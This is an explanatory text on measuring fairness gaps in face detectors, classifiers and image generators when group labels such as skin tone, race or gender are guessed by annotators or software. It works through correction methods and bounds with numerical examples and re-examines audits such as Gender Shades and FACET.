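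A latent-class model suits a perceived label much better than a self-reported one, because the hidden group it finds is whatever annotators tend to agree on. It also offers little protection against related error. An evaluator could fit the model separately to missed and found faces, but related error usually comes from lighting or blur, which affect every annotator who sees the photograph.

### Worst-case bounds

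Some evaluators prefer not to assume anything about how mistakes relate to failures. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study what such evaluators can learn from two separate datasets. One links clues such as surname or address to group membership, and the other links the same clues to outcomes, but neither records both the group and the outcome. An evaluator who borrows an error matrix from elsewhere is in a similar position, with annotators' labels as the clues.

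Kallus and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can determine the gap unless the clues perfectly predict the group or the outcome for almost everyone. The data do limit how large or small the gap can be, and an evaluator can find those limits by counting. The detector missed 225 of the 1,350 people labelled dark. Since 900 of the 1,350 have darker skin and 450 don't, anywhere from none to all of the 225 could be darker-skinned. The detector also missed 875 of the 8,650 people labelled light. Only 100 of the 8,650 have darker skin, and it could have missed anywhere from none to all of them. In total, it missed between 0 and 325 of the 1,000 darker-skinned people.

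If the detector missed no darker-skinned people, all 1,100 misses were lighter-skinned people and the gap is −12.2 points. If it missed 325 darker-skinned people, the gap is 23.9 points. Every value in between is also possible, so we can't tell from the data which group the detector serves worse.

More accurate labels narrow the range. If the evaluator instead uses the majority vote of five annotators whose mistakes are independent, the same calculation gives 8.8 to 10.9 points. The calculation still requires an accurate error matrix for the majority vote. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the range will be wider.

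The same contrast appears in real data. Kallus and colleagues studied 14,903 mortgage applications using only county and income as clues to race, and got wide bounds that always contained the true gap but never excluded zero. Adding income to county hardly helped. They also used records of 4,891 patients to examine a formula for recommending doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Genetic variants, which predict both race and the right dose, were enough to show that the formula recognised a need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. The direction of the gap between White and Black patients remained unclear.

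Elzayn and colleagues applied these worst-case bounds to their voter data. The bounds contained the true gaps but were too wide to show the direction of those gaps. On average, they were 3.8 times as wide as the bracket from the weighted estimate and the slope, which was narrower because it used the extra information in the 1,500 reference labels.

More recently, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combined separate, overlapping datasets to find the possible values of a fairness measure. The bounds consistently contained the true value, and the average of the possible values came close to it. The tests used few variables and one type of fairness measure, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the average elsewhere. In the detector example, giving equal weight to every possible number of misses under each label produces an average gap of 5.8 points, well short of 10.

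### Trying a range of error rates

An evaluator can try a range of plausible values, which is a middle course between assuming one error matrix and assuming nothing. Suppose no one has checked any dark labels in the first running example, but earlier studies suggest that between 50% and 90% of them are correct. The evaluator assumes that 98.8% of light labels are correct. If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's failures, dividing the measured 6.6 points by p + q − 1, as before, gives the true gap.

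| Share of dark labels that are correct | Implied number of darker-skinned people | True gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 775 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 910 | 11.1 |
| 70% | 1,045 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 1,180 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 1,315 | 7.4 |

The measured gap of 6.6 points therefore implies a true gap of between 7.4 and 13.4 points. Accounting for sampling error in the test set widens this range to roughly 5 to 18 points.

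The middle column can be used to narrow the range without identifying anyone. If a survey of the product's users or another outside source shows that 9% to 11% of the people in such images have darker skin, then 59% to 74% of the dark labels must be correct, and the gap is between 9.0 and 11.3 points. The share of light labels that are correct matters much less. With two thirds of dark labels correct, raising that share from 97% to 100% lowers the gap only from 10.3 to 9.8 points.

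The range from 7.4 to 13.4 can be badly wrong if label errors are related to the detector's misses. The division assumes that the detector misses wrongly labelled people as often as it misses others in their true group, which is about 10% of the time for lighter-skinned people. The next table varies the miss rate for lighter-skinned people wrongly labelled as darker-skinned. It keeps the measured results fixed, assuming the detector misses darker-skinned people equally often under either label.

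| Miss rate for lighter-skinned people labelled dark | True gap if 50% of dark labels are correct | If 67% are correct | If 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.2 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 30% | −8.3 | −1.1 | 4.8 |

The possible gap now runs from −8.3 to 24.2 points, although the annotators' labels and the detector's results are the same throughout. When 90% of the dark labels are correct, the gap stays positive in every row because too few labels are wrong to account for it. When two thirds are correct, the gap falls to zero if the detector misses 28% of the lighter-skinned people labelled dark. An evaluator can report that threshold and let readers judge whether a 28% miss rate is plausible for this group. In the dim-photograph example, the rate was 40%.

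### Choosing among the methods

The table compares the methods on the first running example, where the true gap is 10 points and sampling error is left aside.

| Method | Data needed besides the votes | Assumption | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by raw vote share | none | vote shares are calibrated, and people with the same share fail equally often in both groups | 6.6 |
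| Weighted estimate and slope | a small checked subset | calibrated probabilities, and two covariances with the same sign | 5.6 to 10 |
| Dawid and Skene's model, then correction | none, but at least three votes per image | annotators' mistakes are independent of one another and of the detector's failures | 10 |
| Worst-case bounds | an error matrix | the matrix fits the test set | −12.2 to 23.9 |
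| Range of error rates | plausible limits for the error rates | errors unrelated to the detector's failures | 7.4 to 13.4 |

Dawid and Skene's latent-class model gives a single figure, which is the most precise estimate but also the least trustworthy. It is correct here only because the annotators in this example make no shared mistakes, and annotators who look at the same photograph usually do. With no reference labels, it is safer to report a range of error rates together with the tipping point, and to use the model mainly to find careless annotators. There is little reason to weight by raw vote shares.

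Even a few dozen reference labels can help show whether a gap is real if they come from images where the detector failed. The detector missed 225 people labelled dark. If labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's failures, about 80% of those people have darker skin. If two thirds of all dark labels are correct but there is no true gap, only 44% do. An evaluator who reaches 30 of the 225, chosen at random, should find about 24 darker-skinned people in the first case and about 13 in the second.

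## When software guesses the group

Software can label a whole test set for far less than annotators would cost. The software may be a classifier trained on labelled faces, a formula that calculates skin tone from the colours in the picture, or a vision-language model. All three make mistakes, as annotators do, but software tends to repeat its mistake when it labels the same image again. The images it mislabels may also be ones that the model under test gets wrong.

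### Why repeatability misleads

In the test set of 10,000 people, the true gap is 10 points. One annotator's labels give a gap of 6.6 points, and a majority vote of five annotators who make independent mistakes gives 9.9. Suppose a classifier has the same error rates as one annotator. Running it five times produces five identical sets of labels, so their majority vote still gives 6.6. Dawid and Skene's method, which infers error rates from disagreement, doesn't help either. Three identical runs contain no disagreement, so the method estimates that the classifier makes no mistakes and that 1,350 people have darker skin, when the true number is 1,000.

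Vision-language models label images slightly differently from run to run. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign Fitzpatrick types to figures from medical journals, then merged the six types into light, medium and dark bins. A second run on 200 figures gave the same bin for 87.2%. On a separate sample of 129 figures, GPT-4o and a dermatologist chose the same bin for only 67.4%. Averaging many runs would reduce the variation between them but would not remove the errors that GPT-4o makes consistently.

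Combining different programs helps only if they fail on different images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three classifiers on generated faces and found that they agreed closely on gender (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94). The three may all be right, or they may have learned the same mistakes from similar pictures. Classifiers often share training data. The widely used FairFace classifier was trained on the dataset of the same name, whose labels are majority guesses by three crowd workers. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, labels faces with a vision-language model tuned on the same dataset. If these two models agree, part of the reason is that both learned from the same crowd workers' guesses.

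Labelling software can also fail on the same images as the model under test, and it may then give no label instead of a wrong one. Face classifiers usually start by locating the face, and if they find none, the evaluator drops the image. Suppose the labelling software finds every face that the tested detector found, but only 40% of those it missed, and labels each face it finds correctly. Of the 200 darker-skinned people the detector missed, 80 remain in the evaluation, along with 360 of the 900 lighter-skinned people it missed. The miss rates fall to 9.1% and 4.3%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.8. An error matrix built from the remaining images would show no labelling errors. The evaluator should send the unlabelled images to annotators instead of dropping them.

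### Four pixel formulas for the same lesions

Most public collections of skin-lesion images have no skin-tone labels, so researchers have often estimated skin tone by calculating the individual typology angle (ITA) from the pixels. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compared four published ways of calculating ITA on ISIC18, a set of 10,015 close-ups from Austria and Australia.

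The four methods differ mainly in how they pick out healthy skin. The first uses a neural network to separate it from the lesion and takes the median colour. The second selects pixels by colour thresholds. The third takes eight small patches near the edge of the image and keeps the lightest, on the assumption that darker patches contain part of the lesion. The fourth starts by adjusting the colours as if every image were grey on average, although close-ups of skin are not. In the published results, the methods gave clearly different mixes of skin tones for the same images.

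Kalb and colleagues compared the neural-network and patch methods image by image. Of the images that the patch method put in the darkest of six types, the neural network put most in the second-lightest. One cause was the way the ITA formula handles negative yellowness values, which bluish light can produce. With a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of −5, the ordinary arctangent gives an ITA of −76°, which counts as the darkest type. A version of the function that uses the signs of both inputs gives 104°, which counts as the lightest. Switching to that version moved about 21.6% of the images into the lightest type.

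Only eight images came out as type 4 or darker by both methods. A dermatologist thought that even these were probably dark photographs of skin of Fitzpatrick type III or lighter. Kalb and colleagues suspect that ISIC18 contains no dark skin at all.

They also used each set of labels to group the same predictions from one lesion classifier. With the neural network's labels, accuracy declined from type 1 to type 4. With the original patch labels, accuracy was lowest at both ends of the scale, and with the corrected patch labels it was lowest for the lightest skin. Each method would have given the same labels on a second run, so a repeatability check would not have exposed the problem.

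### Training on colorimeter readings

A better approach is to train software to relate pixels to instrument readings. Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026), in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, did this with the New York hospital data in which Weir and colleagues had found almost no match between pixel colours and colorimeter readings. The data cover 64 patients and nearly 4,900 images. One neural network learned to predict the colorimeter's colour values, from which the researchers calculated ITA, and another learned to predict the dermatologist's Fitzpatrick type. The researchers first trained both networks on other skin images, some of them synthetic. They then trained them on four fifths of the patients and tested them on the rest, rotating until every patient had been in a test group.

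| Source of the ITA value | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Clustering of pixel colours | 0.44 |
| Patches of skin | 0.58 |
| Neural network trained on colorimeter readings | 0.94 |
| Colorimeter, repeated readings | 0.98 |

The first three rows compare software with the colorimeter. The network's average error was close to zero, but individual errors were large, with 95% falling between about −22 and +23 degrees. The network could classify someone with a measured ITA of 35°, in the middle of the intermediate band, as anything from tan to very light.

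The correlation of 0.94 also makes the network look more accurate than it is, because the patients' skin tones varied so much. The published errors imply that those skin tones had a standard deviation of about 32 degrees. If it were 12 degrees, errors of the same size would give a correlation of about 0.69. The network is therefore much better suited to describing a varied dataset than to sorting similar people into narrow bands.

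The Fitzpatrick network agreed with the dermatologist less than the crowd labels did, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.66. It rated skin at both ends of the scale too close to the middle, placing type I an average of 1.2 types too dark and type VI an average of 0.85 types too light.

Benčević and colleagues then ran the software on two public datasets. It assigned Fitzpatrick types V and VI to only 0.9% of the images in ISIC 2020 and 0.6% of those in MILK10k. These figures are probably too low, because the software's estimates lean towards the middle of the scale. But even if it missed half of the people with these types, their share of ISIC 2020 would be at most 1.8%. The bigger uncertainty is whether software trained at one hospital works on images from other hospitals' cameras. Nobody can test this until another dataset includes colorimeter readings.

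Other estimators have weaker checks. *MST-AI* (Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimated Monk shades for lesion images, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with manual labels. That correlation would be the same if every estimate were too light or too dark by the same amount, and the manual labels were themselves guesses from images. Everyday photographs are even harder, and Matias and colleagues found that earlier skin-tone software often did little better than chance on them.

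### GPT-4o and a dermatologist

Goyal and colleagues studied how often orthopaedic journals show dark skin. They collected 40,674 figures from 14 open-access journals, removed scans and charts automatically, and ended up with 2,025 figures that showed skin. GPT-4o classified the skin in 65.6% of these as light, 29.6% as medium and 4.8% as dark.

GPT-4o chose the same Fitzpatrick type as the dermatologist for 45.7% of the 129 figures in the dermatologist's sample and came within one type for 90.7%. This agreement was only slightly worse than that between dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study. But GPT-4o rated skin 0.39 types darker on average, and kappa was only 0.22 after binning.

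Binning raised exact agreement from 45.7% to 67.4%, but a program that always answered "light" would have reached 81%, the share of these figures that the dermatologist put in the light bin. Such a program would have a kappa of zero, and GPT-4o's kappa was slightly higher. The sample provides almost no evidence about dark skin, since the dermatologist put only four of the 129 figures in the dark bin and GPT-4o put six there.

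How much labelling errors matter depends on the claim. Goyal and colleagues' main finding is that dark skin is rare in these journals, whereas about 12.6% of US adults had dark skin in their reference survey. GPT-4o tends to rate skin too dark, so labelling errors are unlikely to have created this shortage. The true share of light skin is probably higher than 65.6%.

Their comparison between types of figure is less reliable. GPT-4o put 37.8% of clinical photographs but only 21.8% of photographs taken during surgery in the medium bin. In early tests, it had misclassified pale skin under warm surgical lights as darker skin, so the researchers instructed it to correct for this. If it overcorrected, the instructions caused some of the difference. Checking this would require a dermatologist to label enough figures of both kinds to build a separate error matrix for each.

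The study also shows that software's guesses can stop being repeatable. Goyal and colleagues accessed GPT-4o through a general name that OpenAI can switch to a newer version, and they didn't record which version answered. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

### Other tests of software as a labeller

*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested five open vision-language models on 7,299 images, about three quarters of them generated, with six skin-tone categories. The models were right on 40% to 49% of the images, made similar mistakes and tended to label intermediate tones as lighter. A pixel formula was right on 25%, and its average squared error, 5.9, was about what random guessing would give. A classifier that Lu trained on the same dataset was right on 74%. These scores probably overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because the dataset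 includes only images on which at least four of six annotators agreed.

Gender is easier to guess, but accuracy still varies between datasets. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a gender labeller, built with the help of three vision-language models, that was right on 97% of its own test images but only 90% of those in FACET. For race, *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites the FairFace classifier's accuracy as 93.7% for White people and 75.4% for others, a difference that a single overall figure would hide.

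| Software | Label | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models (Lu) | six skin tones | annotators' consensus | 40–49% correct |
| GPT-4o (Goyal and colleagues) | six Fitzpatrick types | one dermatologist | 46% the same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Mucher and colleagues) | race | two researchers | average kappa 0.72 |
| LAION-400M labeller | gender | FACET's annotators | 90% the same |

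The table compares software only with people who were also looking at the picture. The results show how well software can stand in for an annotator, so they don't reveal errors that annotators and software share.

### Labels for people who do not exist

Labels for generated faces can only describe appearance, so the most defensible categories are those that viewers can tell apart. For this reason, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" when it used the FairFace classifier on 56,000 generated faces. Merging makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can't show, for example, whether a generator leaves out Indian people.

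Even accurate software can misstate who appears in generated images. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of women and men, and the classifier recognises every man but only 94% of the women. Its accuracy is 97%, yet it labels only 47% of the images as women. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) found that a classifier with about 97% accuracy measured one generator's gender shares with a relative error of 5%. The improvements reported for some published methods of making generators fairer were smaller than this error, at 0.3% to 2.4%. Correcting for the classifier's known error rates cut the error to 0.6%.

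That correction assumes the error rates stay the same from prompt to prompt, and they may not. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated faces from prompts that specified gender, race and a trait such as "happy" or "unhappy", then ran three gender classifiers on them. On faces from the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the DeepFace classifier correctly classified 68.7% of the happy women but only 11.3% of the unhappy ones, compared with at least 98.5% of the men whatever the trait.

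If a generator drew equal numbers of women and men for both prompts, DeepFace would label about 35% of the happy people and 6% of the unhappy people as women. An auditor might conclude that the generator associates unhappiness with men. FairFace, which correctly classified 91.3% of the unhappy women, would label about 46% of the unhappy people as women. Doh and colleagues cropped the images to the face, which removed clothing and other clues, so the classifiers might do better on whole pictures. Some of the faces may also have looked male to human viewers, in which case the generator made the mistake.

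The second problem affects any check that treats the prompt as the correct answer. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested its classifier separately for each emotion, and the classifier's label matched the requested gender at least 97% of the time. That is the right test for error related to the prompt, but if the label stands for appearance, viewers' judgements would be a better reference.

Labelling errors can also shrink the disparity an audit measures, which makes a finding of disparity stronger. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label portraits from three generators and compared the racial mix with US census data. Gemini labelled some faces Hispanic that the researchers saw as White. The audit still found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people by 20% for occupation prompts, so the true excess is probably larger. The finding that Imagen overrepresented Hispanic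 people for place prompts is weaker, because the same errors inflate the Hispanic count.

The rest of the picture may affect how software labels skin tone. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested three vision-language models on photographs of 19 people that Schumann and colleagues had released. They chose the best, GPT-5 mini, to label 2,515 portraits from three image generators, one of them also made by OpenAI. Prompts for people from high-income families produced lighter-skinned faces. But if GPT-5 mini also associates wealth with light skin, it might label the same face as lighter when the person wears an expensive suit. The 19-person photo set was not designed to test for this. Maurya and colleagues could check by having annotators label the faces with clothing and background hidden.

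Lighting can change the skin tone a pixel formula calculates, though a suit doesn't. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) calculated Monk shades from pixel colours and found that Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged over 1.6 shades darker than those from OpenAI's generator. Some of that difference could come from dimmer lighting in Gemini's pictures. Viewers might see a smaller difference because they partly allow for lighting, as Cook and colleagues' raters did.

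### Groups guessed from names and dialect

Evaluators who test a language model on real job applications or posts often have only the text to show who wrote it. The usual American method for guessing race from a name is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial mix of people with a given surname with that of the place where the person lives. Suppose half of the people with a surname are Black and half are White. If a neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of the country's White population as of its Black population, BISG gives a resident with that surname a 20% chance of being Black. An evaluator who assigns everyone to the likelier group would label all such residents White.

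In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) compared BISG with large language models on US voter files. The best language model classified 83.8% of voters correctly, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also used first names. The language models did nearly as well without knowing where people lived.

BISG disproportionately labels Black voters in wealthy areas as White. The same kind of error can exaggerate gaps in loan approvals. Dasanaike found that language models reduced the bias this mislabelling causes in estimates of racial gaps.

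Using one language model to label names for an audit of another carries a different risk, because both may be sensitive to the same names. Suppose 600 of 1,000 Black applicants have distinctively Black names. The model under test rejects 30% of those 600 and 20% of everyone else, including the other 400 Black applicants. The true rejection rate for Black applicants is 26%, 6 points above the rate for white applicants. If the labelling model labels only those 600 as Black, the measured gap is 10 points.

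The ten-point figure correctly measures how the model treats distinctively Black names, but that isn't what the evaluation set out to measure. An evaluator can test the effect of names without guessing anyone's race by submitting the same application under different names.

Software that labels authors as Black when a post has features of African American English will miss Black authors who write in standard English and include some authors who aren't Black. If the model under test is a filter that wrongly flags posts in this dialect, the software will pick out the authors whom the filter treats worst, so the measured gap will probably be larger than the actual gap between Black and other authors. It is safer to report the result as a gap between dialects, and to ask authors their race if the evaluation is about race.

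## Reporting an evaluation and judging a published one

Readers can judge a gap between guessed groups only if they know how annotators made the guesses, which was unclear in most of the papers Barrett and colleagues reviewed.

### What to report

An evaluation that relies on guessed labels should state:

- what the label stands for (identity, appearance or measured skin colour), because a guess can be right for one of these and wrong for another;
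- who guessed, what they saw and whether they knew the model's results, because all of this affects which mistakes they make;
- the scale, any bins and the number of people left without a label, because moving a boundary or dropping people can change the gap;
- how far annotators agreed, with the name of the statistic, because the same ratings can look "fair" on one statistic and "excellent" on another;
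- the error matrix, split into the model's failures and successes, or a plain statement that nobody checked the labels, because readers can't correct the gap without it;
- the gap before and after correction, each with an interval, because correction usually moves the estimate and makes it less precise;
- how much labelling error would overturn the finding, because readers can then decide whether that much error is plausible.

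For the face detector tested on 10,000 people, the main result might read: "The detector missed 16.7% of the people whom annotators perceived as darker-skinned and 10.1% of the others, a gap of 6.6 points (95% interval 4.5 to 8.7). After correction with colorimeter readings for 1,000 of these people, the gap is 10 points (4.8 to 15.2)."

Some recent papers already report items like these. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, reports its statistical tests with and without an allowance for label error and marks where the conclusions differ. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) tests how errors in the gender labels might affect a comparison of 2,692 speeches, in which women took the "for" side 92.8% of the time and men 70.1%. Across 1,000 runs that each flipped a random 3% of the gender labels, the gap shrank from 22.7 points to 19.1 on average and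 stayed statistically significant in every run.

Flipping labels at random doesn't show what would happen if the labelling errors were related to what speakers said. The published figures imply that women gave about 390 of the speeches. The gap would disappear if about 100 of the "against" speeches now credited to men were really by women. That is less than 4% of the labels, but nearly all the errors would have to fall on women who spoke against, and it is hard to see why they would. Readers who have these figures can judge how plausible that is.

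For the items about annotators, FHIBE is a good current example to follow. Its documentation includes the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), which answers a standard list of questions about a dataset. Xiang and colleagues also publish an anonymous identifier for the annotator behind each annotation, along with the annotator's age, pronouns and ancestry if disclosed. Other researchers can use the identifiers to check whether a gap depends on one person's labels.

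### Gender Shades

In 2017, face datasets contained few people with darker skin. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one well-known benchmark and 86.2% of another. They built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and used it to test gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

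Buolamwini and Gebru and a third annotator labelled each politician's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type. They judged gender from the politician's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. A dermatologist then gave the definitive skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type. They state the target, the annotators, the scale and the bins, but give no agreement statistic, error matrix or intervals.

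| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value. But its other figures are consistent with the error rates only if the rates are the share of each group that the classifier got wrong, which is how most people have read them.

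Wrong skin types probably don't explain gaps this large. If the dermatologist's mistakes were unrelated to the classifiers' failures, they made the gaps look smaller than they were. For example, if 10% of the darker labels and 5% of the lighter ones among the women were wrong, Microsoft's measured gap of 19.1 points between darker- and lighter-skinned women would correspond to a true gap of 22.5 points.

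Related error could have inflated the gap, but it would have to follow an odd pattern. Microsoft's classifier misclassified about 56 of the women labelled darker-skinned and five of those labelled lighter-skinned. For there to be no true gap, about 30 of those 56 would have to be lighter-skinned women with the wrong label, even if the dermatologist made no mistakes about the women the classifier got right. Only eight of the women labelled darker-skinned sat in European parliaments, so at least 22 of the 30 would have to be lighter-skinned members of African parliaments.

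Bad lighting might cause some errors of this kind, by making a woman look darker and also confusing the classifier. But every Swedish portrait had a shadow on the face, and 95% of the Swedish members still received a lighter type.

One of the paper's own checks is easier to overturn. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and showed a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified about 37 of the 154 darker-skinned women and none of the 27 lighter-skinned women. If annotators had wrongly labelled seven of those misclassified women as darker-skinned, correcting the labels would remove the gap.

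Errors in the gender labels work differently, because the classifier is scored against these labels. If annotators labelled a man as a woman, the classifier would be marked wrong for correctly answering "man". For such mistakes to explain Microsoft's whole error rate on darker-skinned women, about 56 of the 271 people labelled that way would have to be men, despite their names and titles.

A later audit makes that even less likely. Buolamwini and Raji, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), retested the three companies on the same benchmark in August 2018. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. The largest fall, from about 35% to about 4%, must be Face++'s or IBM's, since Microsoft started at 20.8%. Improving a classifier doesn't remove errors caused by wrong gender labels, so unless that company had trained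 on the benchmark's own labels, such errors can explain only a small part of its original error rate. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women.

Other audits found gaps using different tasks and labels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites a 2019 evaluation of face recognition by NIST, the US standards institute, that found false-positive rates differing between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 audit by Scheuerman and colleagues that grouped photographs by gender hashtag, which is closer to a self-reported label. Commercial classifiers did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. *Gender Shades* could not have found these gaps because it used only two gender labels, as did the classifiers it tested.

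### FACET

FACET, which Meta released in 2023, has labels for 49,551 people in scenes covering 52 kinds of people, such as doctors, guitarists and backpackers. Gustafson and colleagues recruited annotators in seven countries, and 165 passed the training, which compared their answers with the researchers' own. One annotator per person judged gender presentation (more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female or outside the gender binary) and age group (under 25, 25 to 65 or over 65). Annotators could also say they couldn't tell, which they did for the age of 21% of people.

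For FACET, three annotators judged each person's skin tone, and each picked at least two neighbouring Monk shades. FACET adds up these votes and puts each person in the group for every shade that received one. The guitarist in the paper's example has one vote for shade 3, two for shade 4, three for shade 5 and one for shade 6, and so belongs to four groups. The sizes of the ten groups add up to 2.7 times the size of the dataset. Neighbouring groups therefore share many people, and someone can be in the shade 10 group because of a single vote. Since the votes are public, a user can apply a stricter rule, such as requiring two votes.

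Gustafson and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a standard person detector. When a detection had to overlap at least 75% with the correct box, the detector found 85.0% of people at shade 1 and 80.4% at shade 10, a gap of 4.6 points. When the required overlap was 50%, the gap was only 1.9 points, so the detector usually found people with the darkest skin but placed the box less precisely. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with around 1,300 people at shade 10, the margin of error on the 4.6-point gap is about 2.3 points.

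Some of FACET's other gaps are much less certain. Detic, a detector that also names what a person is doing, found 55% of younger-looking backpackers and 35% of older-looking ones. The older group has only 53 people, so the margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 14 points.

Unrelated labelling error could be hiding a larger skin-tone gap. For the true gap to be double the measured one, the detector would have to miss 24.2% of people who really are at shade 10, instead of the measured 19.6%. If the detector missed people wrongly labelled shade 10 as rarely as it missed people at shade 1, half of the shade 10 labels would have to be wrong. But most of the wrongly labelled people are probably at shade 9, where the detector missed 18.9%. In that case, 87% of the shade 10 labels would have to be wrong, which is unlikely even with the single-vote rule.

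Far fewer labelling errors could remove the gap if they were related to the detector's failures. The gap would disappear if 5% of the people in the shade 10 group didn't belong there and the detector had missed all of them. They would make up 28% of the people it missed in that group. Underexposed photographs could produce such errors, since they make skin look darker and outlines harder to find. FACET includes labels for lighting, and annotators marked 80% of people as well lit, so an evaluator can check whether the gap remains among them.

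*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that YOLO11 did better on darker skin in FACET, while Faster R-CNN did worse on a similar measure of recall. This offers some reassurance about the labels, because if the gap came from annotators mislabelling people in dark photographs, both detectors would probably show it. The gap seems to depend on the detector, so it would be misleading to quote it as a fact about person detectors in general.

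The same paper estimates that about 10% of FACET's gender labels are wrong, because several models disagreed with 10% to 13% of them and some of the labels looked odd on inspection. This estimate is rough, since the models may share mistakes. Faster R-CNN has a measured gap of 2.4 points in favour of people perceived as more stereotypically male. If annotators mislabelled a tenth of each group, and their errors were unrelated to the detector's failures, the true gap would be about 3.8 points.

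Researchers now also use FACET to test methods for removing bias. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) groups people by perceived gender and replaces gendered words in the captions with "person". Label noise does less harm in such before-and-after comparisons. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's behaviour, they shrink the gaps before and after debiasing by the same factor, so a method that halves the measured gap also halves the true one. The remaining measured gap is still smaller than the true one.

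### Wording the claim

When authors report a result, they should name the group that the annotators actually labelled. Moussi and colleagues describe their labels as perceived ethnicity, but they write in their abstract that detection is notably worse for "faces of Black individuals". Their data support a slightly different claim, that detection is worse for faces that the annotator perceived as Black. To avoid repeating "people perceived as" in every sentence, an author can define the groups once in the abstract and once in the text, then write "faces labelled Black", which is still accurate.

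To claim a gap between self-identified groups, an evaluator needs self-reports for a sample of the same test data and should report the gap corrected for annotator error. High agreement between annotators is no substitute for self-reports. Without them, an evaluator can say that the gap between annotator-labelled groups probably reflects a gap between self-identified groups, as long as the report explains why and states how much labelling error would overturn the claim.

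FACET's annotators placed 95 people outside the gender binary. An evaluator should not present results for this group as results for non-binary people, because the group includes only people who looked non-binary to the annotators.

Skin tone and race also need separate wording. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type because racial categories vary between countries and include people of many skin colours, so their result concerns darker-skinned women in six parliaments, not Black women in general. It is fair to say that the classifiers did worse for darker-skinned women, but the result doesn't establish that skin colour caused the failures. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training data.
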